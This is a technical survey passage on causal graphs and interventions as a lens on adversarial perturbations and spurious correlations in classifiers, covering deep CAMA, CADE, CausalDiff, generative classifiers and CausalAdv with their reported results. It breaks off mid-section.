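# Causal Graphs and Interventions in the Study of Adversarial Perturbations and Spurious Correlations

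## Causal graphs, interventions and the two kinds of failure

A machine-learning model with good test scores can still fail in use because of adversarial perturbations or spurious correlations. An adversarial perturbation is a change of limited size that an attacker makes to an input so that the model errs while the true answer stays the same. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not somewhere else. For example, a classifier trained on cows in pasture may miss a cow on a beach. One line of research describes both failures with causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and with interventions, which set part of a system from outside.

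The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that a model is used on data from the same distribution as its training data. Failures from spurious correlations and from adversarial perturbations both involve a violation of that assumption. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of vision systems that recognise an object reliably but miss it in settings where it rarely appeared in training. They treat adversarial attacks as tiny, targeted violations of the same assumption. A model that relies on a spurious correlation fails because circumstances changed, whereas an attacker searches for the most damaging change they can make. Causal models can specify which parts of a data source changed and which stayed the same.

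### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),  i = 1, …, n

Here PAᵢ (for "parents") is the set of direct causes of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is a random noise term for every other influence on it. The symbol := marks an assignment, which means that the values on the right determine the value on the left, and changing the left side by hand does not change the right. The causal graph is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops.

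Once the noise terms have distributions, the equations generate a joint distribution over all the variables, and it splits into one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Each factor is a mechanism, the rule by which a variable's causes produce it. Other ways of factoring the same joint distribution are equally valid mathematically, but they behave differently when something changes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. Austrian and Swiss stations are at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between the countries, but high places are cold for the same physical reasons in both, so P(T | A) hardly differs. If we instead factor the distribution into P(T) and P(A | T), both factors differ between the countries. The general assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same is called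 independent causal mechanisms, and nearly every causal argument about robustness relies on it.

Observational data alone do not determine the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. For example, stork numbers predict human birth rates across Europe. Storks could increase births, births could attract storks, or economic development could drive both, and all three graphs can produce the same joint distribution over stork numbers and birth rates. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, an experiment or further assumptions.

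### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces a variable's equation with the constant x and cuts the arrows into it. The joint distribution then loses exactly one factor:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = ∏_{i ≠ j} P(xᵢ | paᵢ) if xⱼ = x, and 0 otherwise

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same step as replacing the factor for Xⱼ with one that equals 1 at the chosen value and 0 at any other, while the remaining factors keep their form. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, so P(rain | open umbrellas) is high. Ordering everyone to open an umbrella removes the mechanism by which rain leads people to open umbrellas and does not change the probability of rain.

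That order is a hard intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them. It replaces the old factor with a new conditional distribution. For example, a city that hands out free umbrellas performs a soft intervention, because people still open umbrellas in response to rain, but more of them do.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular instance if a variable had been different and everything it does not affect had stayed the same. Whether exercise lowers the rate of heart failure is a question about an intervention, while whether a particular patient would have avoided heart failure if she had taken up exercise a year ago is a question about a counterfactual. *Where and How to Attack* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) computes counterfactuals in the usual three steps. Abduction recovers the noise terms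 from what actually happened, action performs the intervention, and prediction runs the equations again with the recovered noise. Suppose that Y := 2X + U, where U averages zero, and that one case had X = 1 and Y = 5. Abduction gives U = 3. Setting X = 2 then gives Y = 7 for this case, whereas the average of Y over all cases under do(X = 2) is 4. A causal graph with its conditional probabilities is enough to calculate the average, but calculating the value for this case also requires the equation.

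### Confounders, colliders and the backdoor formula

Two variables can correlate because a path in the graph connects them, even if the arrows on it don't all point the same way. In a chain, X → C → Y, the association between X and Y passes through C, and conditioning on C (looking only at cases with the same value of C) removes it. A confounder is a common cause, X ← C → Y. It makes X and Y correlate even though neither causes the other, and conditioning on it also removes the correlation. A collider is a common effect, X → C ← Y. In this case X and Y are independent, but they become dependent when we condition on C.

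*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of ear infections and throat infections that occur independently in the population. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, those without an ear infection are more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have had some other reason to come. A dataset conditions on a collider in the same way whenever the variables being studied affect who is included. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) describe phone-based studies of Parkinson's disease in which younger people enrol more readily because they are comfortable with technology, and ill people because they have a personal reason to take part. Enrolment therefore creates an association between age and illness among the participants, in addition to any biological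 link.

*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) uses "confounder" for common causes and for other variables that create spurious correlations. This broader usage can hide a practical difference, because adjusting for a common cause removes bias, while adjusting for a common effect creates it.

An analyst who has recorded the confounder can work out the result of an intervention without performing it. Take the graph X ← C → Y, with or without a further arrow X → Y. Its joint distribution is P(c) P(x | c) P(y | x, c). The intervention do(X = x) deletes the factor P(x | c), and summing what remains over c gives the backdoor formula:

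P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x), differs from the interventional probability P(y | do(x)) only in its weights. Seeing x is evidence about c, so the weights shift towards the values of c that usually accompany x, whereas setting x leaves them at P(c). *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) defines "no confounding" as the equality of the two probabilities.

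The formula is named after backdoor paths, which are paths between X and Y that begin with an arrow into X. It holds for any set of variables C that blocks all of these paths and contains no effect of X, but it can't be used if C hasn't been measured. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) face this problem because C consists of image patterns too faint for people to notice. They instead use an instrumental variable, an outside influence on X that is independent of C.

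### A worked example: cows on green backgrounds

Suppose a collection of animal photographs comes in equal numbers from two habitats, grassland and sand. The background is green in 90 per cent of the grassland pictures and 10 per cent of the sand pictures. A cow appears in 80 per cent of the grassland pictures and 20 per cent of the sand pictures. Background colour does not influence which animal is there, so the graph is green ← habitat → cow.

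Half of all the pictures have a green background (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and 90 per cent of those come from grassland. Therefore

P(cow | green) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Now someone paints every background green. The paint carries no information about habitat, so each habitat goes back to a weight of one half:

P(cow | do(green)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is just the share of cows in the whole collection.

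A soft intervention can have a worse effect. Suppose drought turns most of the grassland brown and irrigation turns most of the sand green, so that the background is green in 10 per cent of grassland pictures and 90 per cent of sand pictures. Habitat still affects background colour, but P(cow | green) is now 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

A model trained on the original collection with only the background colour as input outputs 0.74 for green. That figure is correct as long as new pictures come from the same source.

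| How the background came to be green | Share of cows among such pictures | Model's output for "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Found, as in the training collection | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Painted, whatever the habitat | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Found, after drought and irrigation | 0.26 | 0.74 |

### The label and the prediction

The last column does not change because the true label Y and the model's output Ŷ have different causes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that an algorithm's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations between the corresponding things in the world, where the attribute to be predicted may cause the features. Habitat confounds background and Y, so P(Y | do(green)) ≠ P(Y | green). A trained model's output depends only on its input, and green pixels are the same input whether they come from grass or paint,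 so background and Ŷ have no confounder and P(Ŷ | do(green)) = P(Ŷ | green).

Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, build the same point into a definition. Their "predictive graph" allows only one kind of edge between a feature and the prediction, an arrow from the feature to the prediction, which rules out hidden common causes. One of their examples is a model that predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In the model's graph, changing the prescription can change the predicted symptom, even though it has no effect on the actual symptom in a conventional medical graph of these variables.

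The input as a whole is not confounded with the output, but its parts can be. Janzing and colleagues consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observing x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x₁ must then also be 1, but setting x₂ = 1 leaves it at ½, because the function does not depend on x₂. Finding out which pixels matter to a classifier therefore requires changing them, since correlations between pixels and outputs can be misleading.

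The confounding lies in the training data and reaches the model through its parameters. Chaibub Neto and colleagues draw this as a graph in which the trained model is a function of the training features and labels, M = g₁(X_train, Y_train), and a prediction is a function of the model and the test features, Ŷ = g₂(M, X_test). In their Parkinson's data, age affects both the illness and the way people walk, so a classifier trained on walking patterns can learn to detect age.

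They checked whether each correction method produced the pattern of correlations it should. Matching ill and healthy participants by age should make age independent of illness, and it did. Removing the part of each feature that age explains should make the predictions independent of age among people with the same disease status, but the classifier still learned the age signal. The test has to compare people with the same status because, as *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) points out, even the predictions of a model that makes no use of a confounder correlate with it if the true label does.

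### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. A core feature has a relation to the label that the designers intend to hold wherever people use the system. Which features count as spurious depends on the intended use as well as the data. For example, a green background is a good predictor for someone who will only photograph the same two habitats in the same season.

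*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls the "urban legend" of a neural network that classified tanks with high accuracy but relied on the weather or the time of day, which differed between types of tank only because of how the pictures were collected. Whether or not the story is true, ordinary training can produce this kind of failure. Empirical risk minimisation, the usual method, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data, and *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) observes that this average does not distinguish causal signals from non-causal ones.

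Fragile predictors can arise without any confounder. Cai and colleagues show how with four linear equations, which are simplest when every coefficient and every noise variance equals 1:

x₁ := u₁  y := x₁ + u_y  x₃ := u₃  x₂ := x₃ + y + u₂

The best linear prediction of y from the other three variables is ŷ = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₃. Only x₁ is a cause of y, while x₂ is an effect of y and x₃ is independent of y. The prediction still uses x₃ because x₂ is a collider, and subtracting x₃ from x₂ gives a cleaner measure of y. If an attacker adds η to x₂, y does not change but the prediction shifts by η/2. If the attacker instead adds η to x₃ and lets the change carry through to x₂, the two shifts cancel and the prediction stays the same.

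Cai and colleagues consider the model that uses only the cause, here ŷ = x₁, the most robust. But it is less accurate on undisturbed data, with a mean squared error of 1 against ½ for the full regression. Adding η to x₂ raises the full regression's error to ½ + η²/4, so the cause-only model has the lower error only when η exceeds √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. Whether to give up a predictive but fragile feature therefore depends on how large future changes will be, which a causal graph does not show.

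### Adversarial perturbations

Let f_θ be a classifier with parameters θ, L its loss, x an input and y the true label. A size-limited attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The number ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. With p = ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε; with p = 2, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. This limit stands in for the real requirement, that the true label stay the same, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard such norm balls as a crude approximation to what human vision tolerates.

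Three attacks are common in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving each pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, projects the result back to within ε of the original image. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts the model as fooled if any of them succeeds.

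Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it varies greatly with the attack. Tang and colleagues report results for an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The network classifies 94.42 per cent of clean images correctly, 30.82 per cent under FGSM, 0.04 per cent under ten steps of PGD and none under AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would suggest that the network keeps about a third of its accuracy under attack.

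Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation finds a bad perturbation for the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to withstand it. Schölkopf and colleagues place this objective within a wider one, in which a predictor g minimises its worst expected loss over a set 𝓔 of distributions:

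min_g max_{P′ ∈ 𝓔} E_{P′} [ L(g(X), Y) ]

Each distribution in 𝓔 results from some intervention on a causal graph. If the interventions are an attacker's perturbations, the objective is adversarial training. If they are natural changes, such as a new location or a different camera, each produces what the literature calls an environment, and the objective describes protection against spurious correlations. The same formula therefore covers both kinds of failure, with a different set of interventions for each. Someone has to specify that set, and Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the error can be arbitrarily large when the environments available in training do not cover the possible ones.

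### Predicting effects from causes, and causes from effects

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when the input causes the label and anticausal when the label causes the input. Predicting from a genetic sequence how a cell will splice it is causal. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the strokes. They assume that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

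Under that assumption the two directions respond differently to change. In the causal direction, P(Y | X) is itself the mechanism, so it survives a shift in the inputs, although a rule fitted to finite data may still be poor in regions where training inputs were scarce. In the anticausal direction the mechanism is P(X | Y), and the quantity that the classifier needs is a mixture:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

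Suppose that 90 per cent of 7s and 10 per cent of 1s have a long stroke across the top, and that a pile of papers contains only these two digits. If 1s and 7s are equally common, a digit with a top stroke is a 7 with probability 0.9. If only one digit in ten is a 7, that probability falls to 0.5, although nobody's handwriting has changed.

This asymmetry can be tested with unlabelled inputs. They carry information only about P(X), so they should not help in causal problems but may help in anticausal ones. The 2012 paper tested this by re-analysing published results. In regression, adding unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets that the paper classed as anticausal (p = 0.0156) and made no significant difference on the nine it classed as causal (p = 0.6523). The classification was the paper's own judgement, and 0.0156 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided version of its test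 can return for seven datasets. The evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but limited.

With images, the causal direction between image and label depends on how the dataset was made. Schölkopf and colleagues (2021) describe three ways to produce the same collection of digits. A writer may draw digits from a list of labels, so that label causes image. She may choose the digits herself and record a label beside each, so that her choice is a confounder of image and label. Or a person may label existing images, so that image causes label. All three could result in the same classifier, but the meaning of a perturbation differs. In the first two cases, no arrow runs from image to label, and altering the pixels cannot alter what the writer meant to write. In the third, the arrow exists, and the label stays the same only if the annotator would still give the same answer, which the budget ε is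 supposed to ensure.

The same paper conjectures that attacks should be harder to find in the annotator's case, since the classifier then approximates a causal mechanism, which holds under every permitted intervention. This prediction looks doubtful for ordinary networks. In many standard image datasets, annotators supplied or checked the labels by looking at the pictures, yet undefended classifiers trained on these datasets are still vulnerable to attacks. The paper allows for this, noting that an attack can exploit the gap between the learned function and the true one. Its supporting evidence is also indirect, because it comes from a defence for the anticausal case, which models how labels generate images and classifies by working backwards from image to label.

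Causal direction matters for spurious features too. The linear example's rule of using only causes of the label cannot work for an anticausal image classifier, because the image is an effect of the label and discarding effects would leave no input. The image also has other causes, such as position, lighting and style, which are called nuisance factors when they do not change the label. As Cai and colleagues note, the image is therefore a common effect, or collider, of the label and these other causes. Every classifier conditions on that collider, so the label and nuisance factors become dependent given the image even if they were independent in the world. The outline of the cow and the colour of the ground reach the model in the same grid of pixels. Whether their causes can be separated using the data is a question of identifiability, meaning whether data and assumptions together leave only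 one answer, up to stated harmless changes.

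## Deep CAMA: treating an input perturbation as an intervention on a nuisance cause

A classifier with a model of how the label and nuisance factors together produce an image could pick the label that best explains the image while allowing for the nuisance factors. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built such a classifier and called it deep CAMA, short for "causal manipulation augmented model". They were responding to a weakness of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set. A standard network trained on MNIST, a dataset of centred handwritten digits, makes many errors when the digits move off centre. Adding shifted digits to the training set helped with shifts in the same direction but made the network worse at shifts in the other direction. Even a convolutional network, which is designed to tolerate shifts better,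 got worse at horizontal shifts after training on vertical ones. Since a training set can't include every possible alteration, Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could handle new ones.

### Which perturbations are valid

Their causal graph gives the image X three causes:

Y → X,  Z → X,  M → X

Y is the label, here the digit. M stands for causes that someone could manipulate, such as position, rotation or added noise. Z stands for the remaining causes, which nobody can manipulate in this setting, such as the writer's style. In medical data, a patient's genes would belong to Z and scanner settings to M.

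Zhang and colleagues call a perturbation valid only if it is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged. An intervention on Y would change the correct answer, so a classifier would be right to change its output. By definition, an attacker cannot manipulate Z. Unlike the budget ε, this definition does not limit the size of the change, so moving a digit a third of the way across the image is valid even though it alters many pixels.

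The definition is useful because causal mechanisms are independent, so setting M changes where the digit is but not the rule p(x | y, z, m) by which digit, style and position produce pixels. A model that has learned this rule should therefore be able to reuse it on manipulated images.

### How the model works

Deep CAMA factorises the joint distribution according to the graph, with neural networks (parameters θ) for the last factor:

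p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p_θ(x | y, z, m)

In real training data, Y might influence M, for instance if people write some digits further to the left. Zhang and colleagues leave out the arrow from Y to M because an intervention on M would remove it anyway.

Training on clean images treats them as the result of do(m = 0), which means "no manipulation". As no arrow enters M, this equals ordinary conditioning on m = 0. The probability of an image and its label is then an integral over all possible styles:

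p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = ∫ p_θ(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) dz

This integral is too hard to compute, so a second network q proposes styles that are plausible for the given image. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral, and then moving the logarithm inside the average, gives a lower bound:

log p(x, y | do(m = 0)) ≥ E_q [ log ( p_θ(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ) ]

Training maximises the right-hand side, which the literature calls the evidence lower bound.

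If the training set also contains manipulated images, the model infers M for them. It needs to know which images someone has manipulated, but not how. The inference network has two parts:

q(z, m | x, y) = q(z | x, y, m) q(m | x)

The second part does not depend on the label. Strictly, this contradicts the graph, because the image is a collider of Y and M. Zhang and colleagues accept this approximation, which lets the model estimate m at test time, when the label is missing.

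To classify a new image, the model draws a value of m from q(m | x). For each candidate label c it then draws K styles z₁, …, z_K and adds up how well they explain the image:

score(c) = log Σₖ p_θ(x | c, zₖ, m) p(c) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x, c, m)

Each score approximates log p(x, y = c) up to a constant shared by all labels, so normalising across the labels gives p(y | x) by Bayes' rule.

The last step is to fine-tune the model at test time on unlabelled, manipulated images. Because their labels are unknown, the objective sums over every possible label c, log Σ_c exp(ELBO(x, c)), where ELBO is the lower bound with M inferred. Fine-tuning updates only the network that infers m from the image and the network that processes m when generating an image. The parts for Y, for Z and for merging the causes stay fixed, because an intervention on M does not change how the digit and the style affect the image.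 The objective also includes labelled training data so that the model keeps its accuracy on clean images.

### Results on shifts, attacks and measurements

On shifted MNIST digits, deep CAMA without fine-tuning did only slightly better than a standard network, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it is more robust. Fine-tuning on digits with the same kind of shift clearly improved accuracy. One per cent of the manipulated test images was enough, although the main experiments used half of them. Fine-tuning on a different shift did not reduce accuracy, whereas augmenting the standard network's training data with a different shift did. When the training set included shifted digits, the model also learned to separate position from identity. Reconstructing an off-centre digit with m set to 0 moved it back to the centre without changing which digit it was.

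The paper also tests FGSM and PGD attacks on MNIST. Deep CAMA trained on clean images withstood both much better than the standard network, and fine-tuning on the attacked images raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean images.

Natural images were harder to classify, and Zhang and colleagues note that fully generative classifiers of this type stayed below 50 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They therefore used only two of its ten classes, aeroplanes and frogs. Deep CAMA classified 88.85 per cent of the clean images correctly, against 95.60 per cent for a convolutional network, but it was more robust to attack. Fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 percentage points to its accuracy under attack, though PGD with ε = 0.2 defeated the fine-tuned model too.

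A more general version handles tables of measurements, in which Y has observed parents A, children X and co-parents C (the other causes of X). The test data were synthetic, with 1,000 examples, 450 of them for training. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the co-parents and let the change carry through to the children, the standard network's accuracy fell steeply while deep CAMA's held up much better. They explain this by the form of the prediction:

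p(y | a, x, c) = p(y | a) p(x | y, c) / Σ_y′ p(y′ | a) p(x | y′, c)

Shifting C changes none of the factors on the right. However, the left-hand side is the quantity that a standard network estimates, so a perfectly trained standard network would be just as robust to this shift. Deep CAMA's advantage must therefore come from how it extrapolates from 450 examples to values outside their range. This is a practical advantage, but the graph alone does not imply it.

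This version also needs the correct graph. Zhang and colleagues tested incorrect graphs by labeling some children of Y as co-parents. Accuracy fell, but deep CAMA remained more accurate than the standard network when only a few variables were misplaced. In a harsher test, they swapped children with co-parents. Swapping one pair reduced robustness only slightly, but swapping several made it much worse.

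### Why an attack differs from a shift

The paper first describes adversarial attacks as a specific type of intervention on M. It later warns that they may not be valid perturbations, because they depend on Y, and concludes that its design excludes gradient-based attacks. This exclusion matters because gradient-based attacks are the standard test of robustness.

An attacker sees the clean image x₀, knows the label and has the classifier's parameters θ, and uses all three to choose m. As x₀ is itself an effect of Y and Z, M now depends on both. This is a soft intervention, which replaces p(m) with an attack rule π(m | y, z, θ). The probability of an image given its label changes accordingly:

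Independent manipulation: p(x | y) = ∫∫ p(z) p(m) p_θ(x | y, z, m) dz dm

Attack: p(x | y) = ∫∫ p(z) π(m | y, z, θ) p_θ(x | y, z, m) dz dm

The mechanism p_θ(x | y, z, m) is the same in both lines, as the causal argument requires. But if an attacker chose the manipulation, a classifier that applies Bayes' rule with p(m) gives the possible manipulations the wrong weights.

For example, let y be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let m be −1, 0 or 1, and let x := 2y + m. If m is always 1, the unlabelled values of x are 1 and 3. No other constant m produces both values, so a model that adapts to them recovers every label. Now suppose an attacker sets m = 1 when y = 0 and m = −1 when y = 1. Every x then equals 1, and no classifier can do better than guessing, although the equation for x hasn't changed. Real attacks of the usual size are less extreme, because people can still read the label.

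The argument largely holds for shifts, because position does not depend on the digit and many test images share the same manipulation, so the model can learn it without labels. In attacks, however, M depends on Y and Z, and each image receives its own perturbation.

The gains from fine-tuning under attack need a different explanation. In the experiment with aeroplanes and frogs, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the adversarial examples before and after fine-tuning on them, so the attacker chose the perturbations before the model changed. An attacker who anticipated the fine-tuning could attack the updated model instead.

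*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later tested deep CAMA on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Deep CAMA classified 32.19 per cent of clean images correctly and 3.38 per cent under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With clean accuracy that low, the result mostly reflects a weak image model and is little evidence for or against the causal idea. One response to the problem of dependence is to give the perturbation its own variable in the graph, as the defence CausalAdv does. Another is to study what an attacker could do with the graph.

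### CADE: using the graph to choose an attack

Cai and colleagues' attack method, CADE (for "counterfactual adversarial examples"), uses the graph to select which variables to change and then computes what else would change as a result. In a loan application, for example, an attacker who alters the income must also alter the debt-to-income ratio, or the application will look inconsistent.

Their linear example, in which a change to a child moved the prediction and a change to a co-parent did not, is a case of a general formula for the label given everything else:

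p(y | x) ∝ p(y | pa_y) ∏_{children i of y} p(xᵢ | paᵢ)

A co-parent's mechanism does not appear in this product, so replacing it leaves p(y | x) unchanged, provided the effects carry through to the children. Replacing the mechanism of a child removes a factor that contains y, so p(y | x) changes and a model fitted to the old distribution makes errors. Cai and colleagues rule out interventions on y and its parents, since these could change the true label. That leaves the children as the main targets, alone or with co-parents.

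The results on synthetic measurements with linear equations matched this analysis. Changing a child increased the error of both a linear model and a small neural network, but changing the co-parent did not. Letting the change to a child carry through to the child's own effects increased the error more than changing the child alone.

For images, CADE encodes a picture into causal variables, changes some of them, updates their effects and decodes the result. In one test, a classifier had to predict a pendulum's angle from synthetic pictures in which the pendulum's shadow depends on that angle and on the angle of the light. Changing the shadow's length fooled a ResNet-50 network in 98.6 per cent of cases. Changing the light, a co-parent of the pendulum's angle, should have had little effect but succeeded in 75.3 per cent of cases, and random changes to the light succeeded in 57.7 per cent. Cai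 and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits other weaknesses in the classifier and that flaws in the generated images contribute. Such flaws can easily change the predicted class, because the task divides a range of 45 degrees into 50 classes, each less than one degree wide. The success rates therefore overstate how much the choice of variables contributes.

CADE's examples transferred well between networks. Those that altered the light and both properties of the shadow fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in 98.6 per cent of cases, against 0.3 per cent for PGD examples made on the same source network. The ResNet-50 had been trained on small pixel changes but not on moved shadows. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to tell whether a person is young. CADE succeeded in 75.8 per cent of cases when it could use the network's gradients, compared with 100 per cent for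 PGD. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete causal graph and call obtaining the graph an open challenge. These success rates also depend on the assumption that a face keeps its age label after edits to features such as the hairline.

### CausalDiff: separating label features from the rest

CausalDiff returns to defence, with a much stronger image generator than deep CAMA's. Its graph is

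Y ← S → X ← Z

Here S stands for the features that determine the label and Z for everything else in the image, such as fur colour or background. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use no separate variable for manipulations and instead hope that the effect of a perturbation will end up in Z, which the classifier ignores.

The generator is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and it takes S and Z as additional inputs. The training objective rewards information about the image in S and Z and information about the label in S, and penalises information shared between S and Z. It also limits how much detail about the image S and Z can carry. If the graph is correct, S and Z are independent and share no information, so the penalty pushes the learned features towards that independence.

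To classify an input, the model first uses the diffusion model to move it towards a more probable image, which should remove some of the perturbation. It then searches for the S and Z that best reproduce the cleaned image, and predicts the label from S alone.

The comparison below uses CIFAR-10. The StAdv attack warps an image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. The perturbation limit for AutoAttack is ε = 8/255.

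| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | StAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against pixel changes | 93.36 | 70.90 | 2.93 |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 89.45 |
| CausalDiff, cleaning step and ordinary classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 | 82.23 |
| CausalDiff, complete | 90.23 | 83.01 | 89.84 |

Adversarial training protected well against the kind of attack used in training but hardly at all against warping. The score-based generative classifier also models how labels produce images, yet it classified none of the attacked images correctly, so a generative model is not enough for adversarial robustness. Under AutoAttack, inferring S and Z added about 8 points to what cleaning alone achieved, which is the most direct evidence that separating them helps.

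The level of robustness is less certain. The developers ran these tests themselves, although they let the attacker use gradients through all three steps. Defences with random steps are hard to attack properly, and estimates of their strength vary with the attack method. In the same paper, DiffPure, another defence that cleans images by diffusion, keeps 53.12 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.40 per cent under a different attack with the same ε. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, CausalDiff reached 56.25 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 53.12 for the robust diffusion classifier, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 65.62 per cent compared with 80.47. All of these tests used images of 32 by 32 pixels.

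CausalDiff also has no safeguard against spurious correlations, because its objective encourages S to encode any information about the label, including a background that happens to predict it.

### Generative classifiers on realistic images

Modelling how inputs arise has since helped with realistic images, but the best evidence concerns changes in the data rather than attacks. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) use a simpler model than deep CAMA or CausalDiff. They train a diffusion model to generate images from labels, without separating the other causes. To classify an image, they add noise to it, let the model remove the noise under each candidate label, and choose the label with the smallest error. For text, they use a language model that predicts the words from the label.

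They compared these classifiers with standard training and with three remedies for spurious features, on five benchmarks. They trained all the classifiers from scratch, without information about the spurious feature. The figures are accuracies on the worst-affected group of examples, except for Camelyon, where accuracy is measured at a hospital absent from the training data.

| Benchmark | Standard training (%) | Best of three remedies (%) | Generative classifier (%) |
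|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type, with misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA: blond hair, which correlates with gender | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon: tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW: satellite images from other years and regions | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The gains on tissue slides and satellite images, where accuracy on familiar data also improved, are the most relevant to real use. On CelebA, the generative classifier beat the best remedy by only half a point. On CivilComments, its accuracy on familiar data fell from 90.6 to 79.8 per cent.

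Li and colleagues attribute the generative classifier's advantage to its training objective. Once a standard classifier can label most examples correctly from the background, its loss on them is close to zero, so training does little to teach it what the bird looks like. A generative model has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about both. On CivilComments, the training signal from typical examples soon vanished in the standard classifier but not in the generative one, which supports this explanation. Training a classifier to predict the text as well as the label, without generating the text from the label, did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4 per cent with that extra task and 35.7 per cent without it, against 61.4 per cent for the generative classifier.

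None of this requires the model to identify which features are causal. Li and colleagues show this with artificial data that has one core feature, one spurious feature that agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many noise features. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), a simple generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the classifier did worse than logistic regression, a standard non-generative method, on both familiar and shifted data. The generative classifier gives the most weight to the features that predict the label most consistently, which helps only if those are the core features.

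The method is also slow. Classifying one image from most of these benchmarks takes 100 noise samples for each possible label, and Li and colleagues say the method currently requires an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models.

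## CausalAdv: attributing adversarial examples to the association between label and style

Deep CAMA had trouble with attacks because an attacker chooses the manipulation after seeing the image and its label. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) include that choice in their causal graph and argue that adversarial examples have the same origin as other failures from spurious correlation. The 2022 conference version is titled *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*.

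### The graph and its two interventions

The graph has three parts:

S → X ← C → Y,  (X, Y, θ) → E,  X → X̃ ← E

C is the content of the image, meaning the causes that matter for the task. S is the style, meaning all other causes of the image, and the graph makes it independent of C. E is the perturbation, and X̃ = X + E is the image that the classifier receives. The perturbation has its own equation,

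E := M(X, Y, θ, U_E),

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and U_E for chance, such as the random starting point of a PGD attack. The arrows into E represent what the attacker knows. Without the arrow from θ, the graph describes a black-box attack, in which the attacker does not know the parameters. Without the arrow from X, it describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model on many images.

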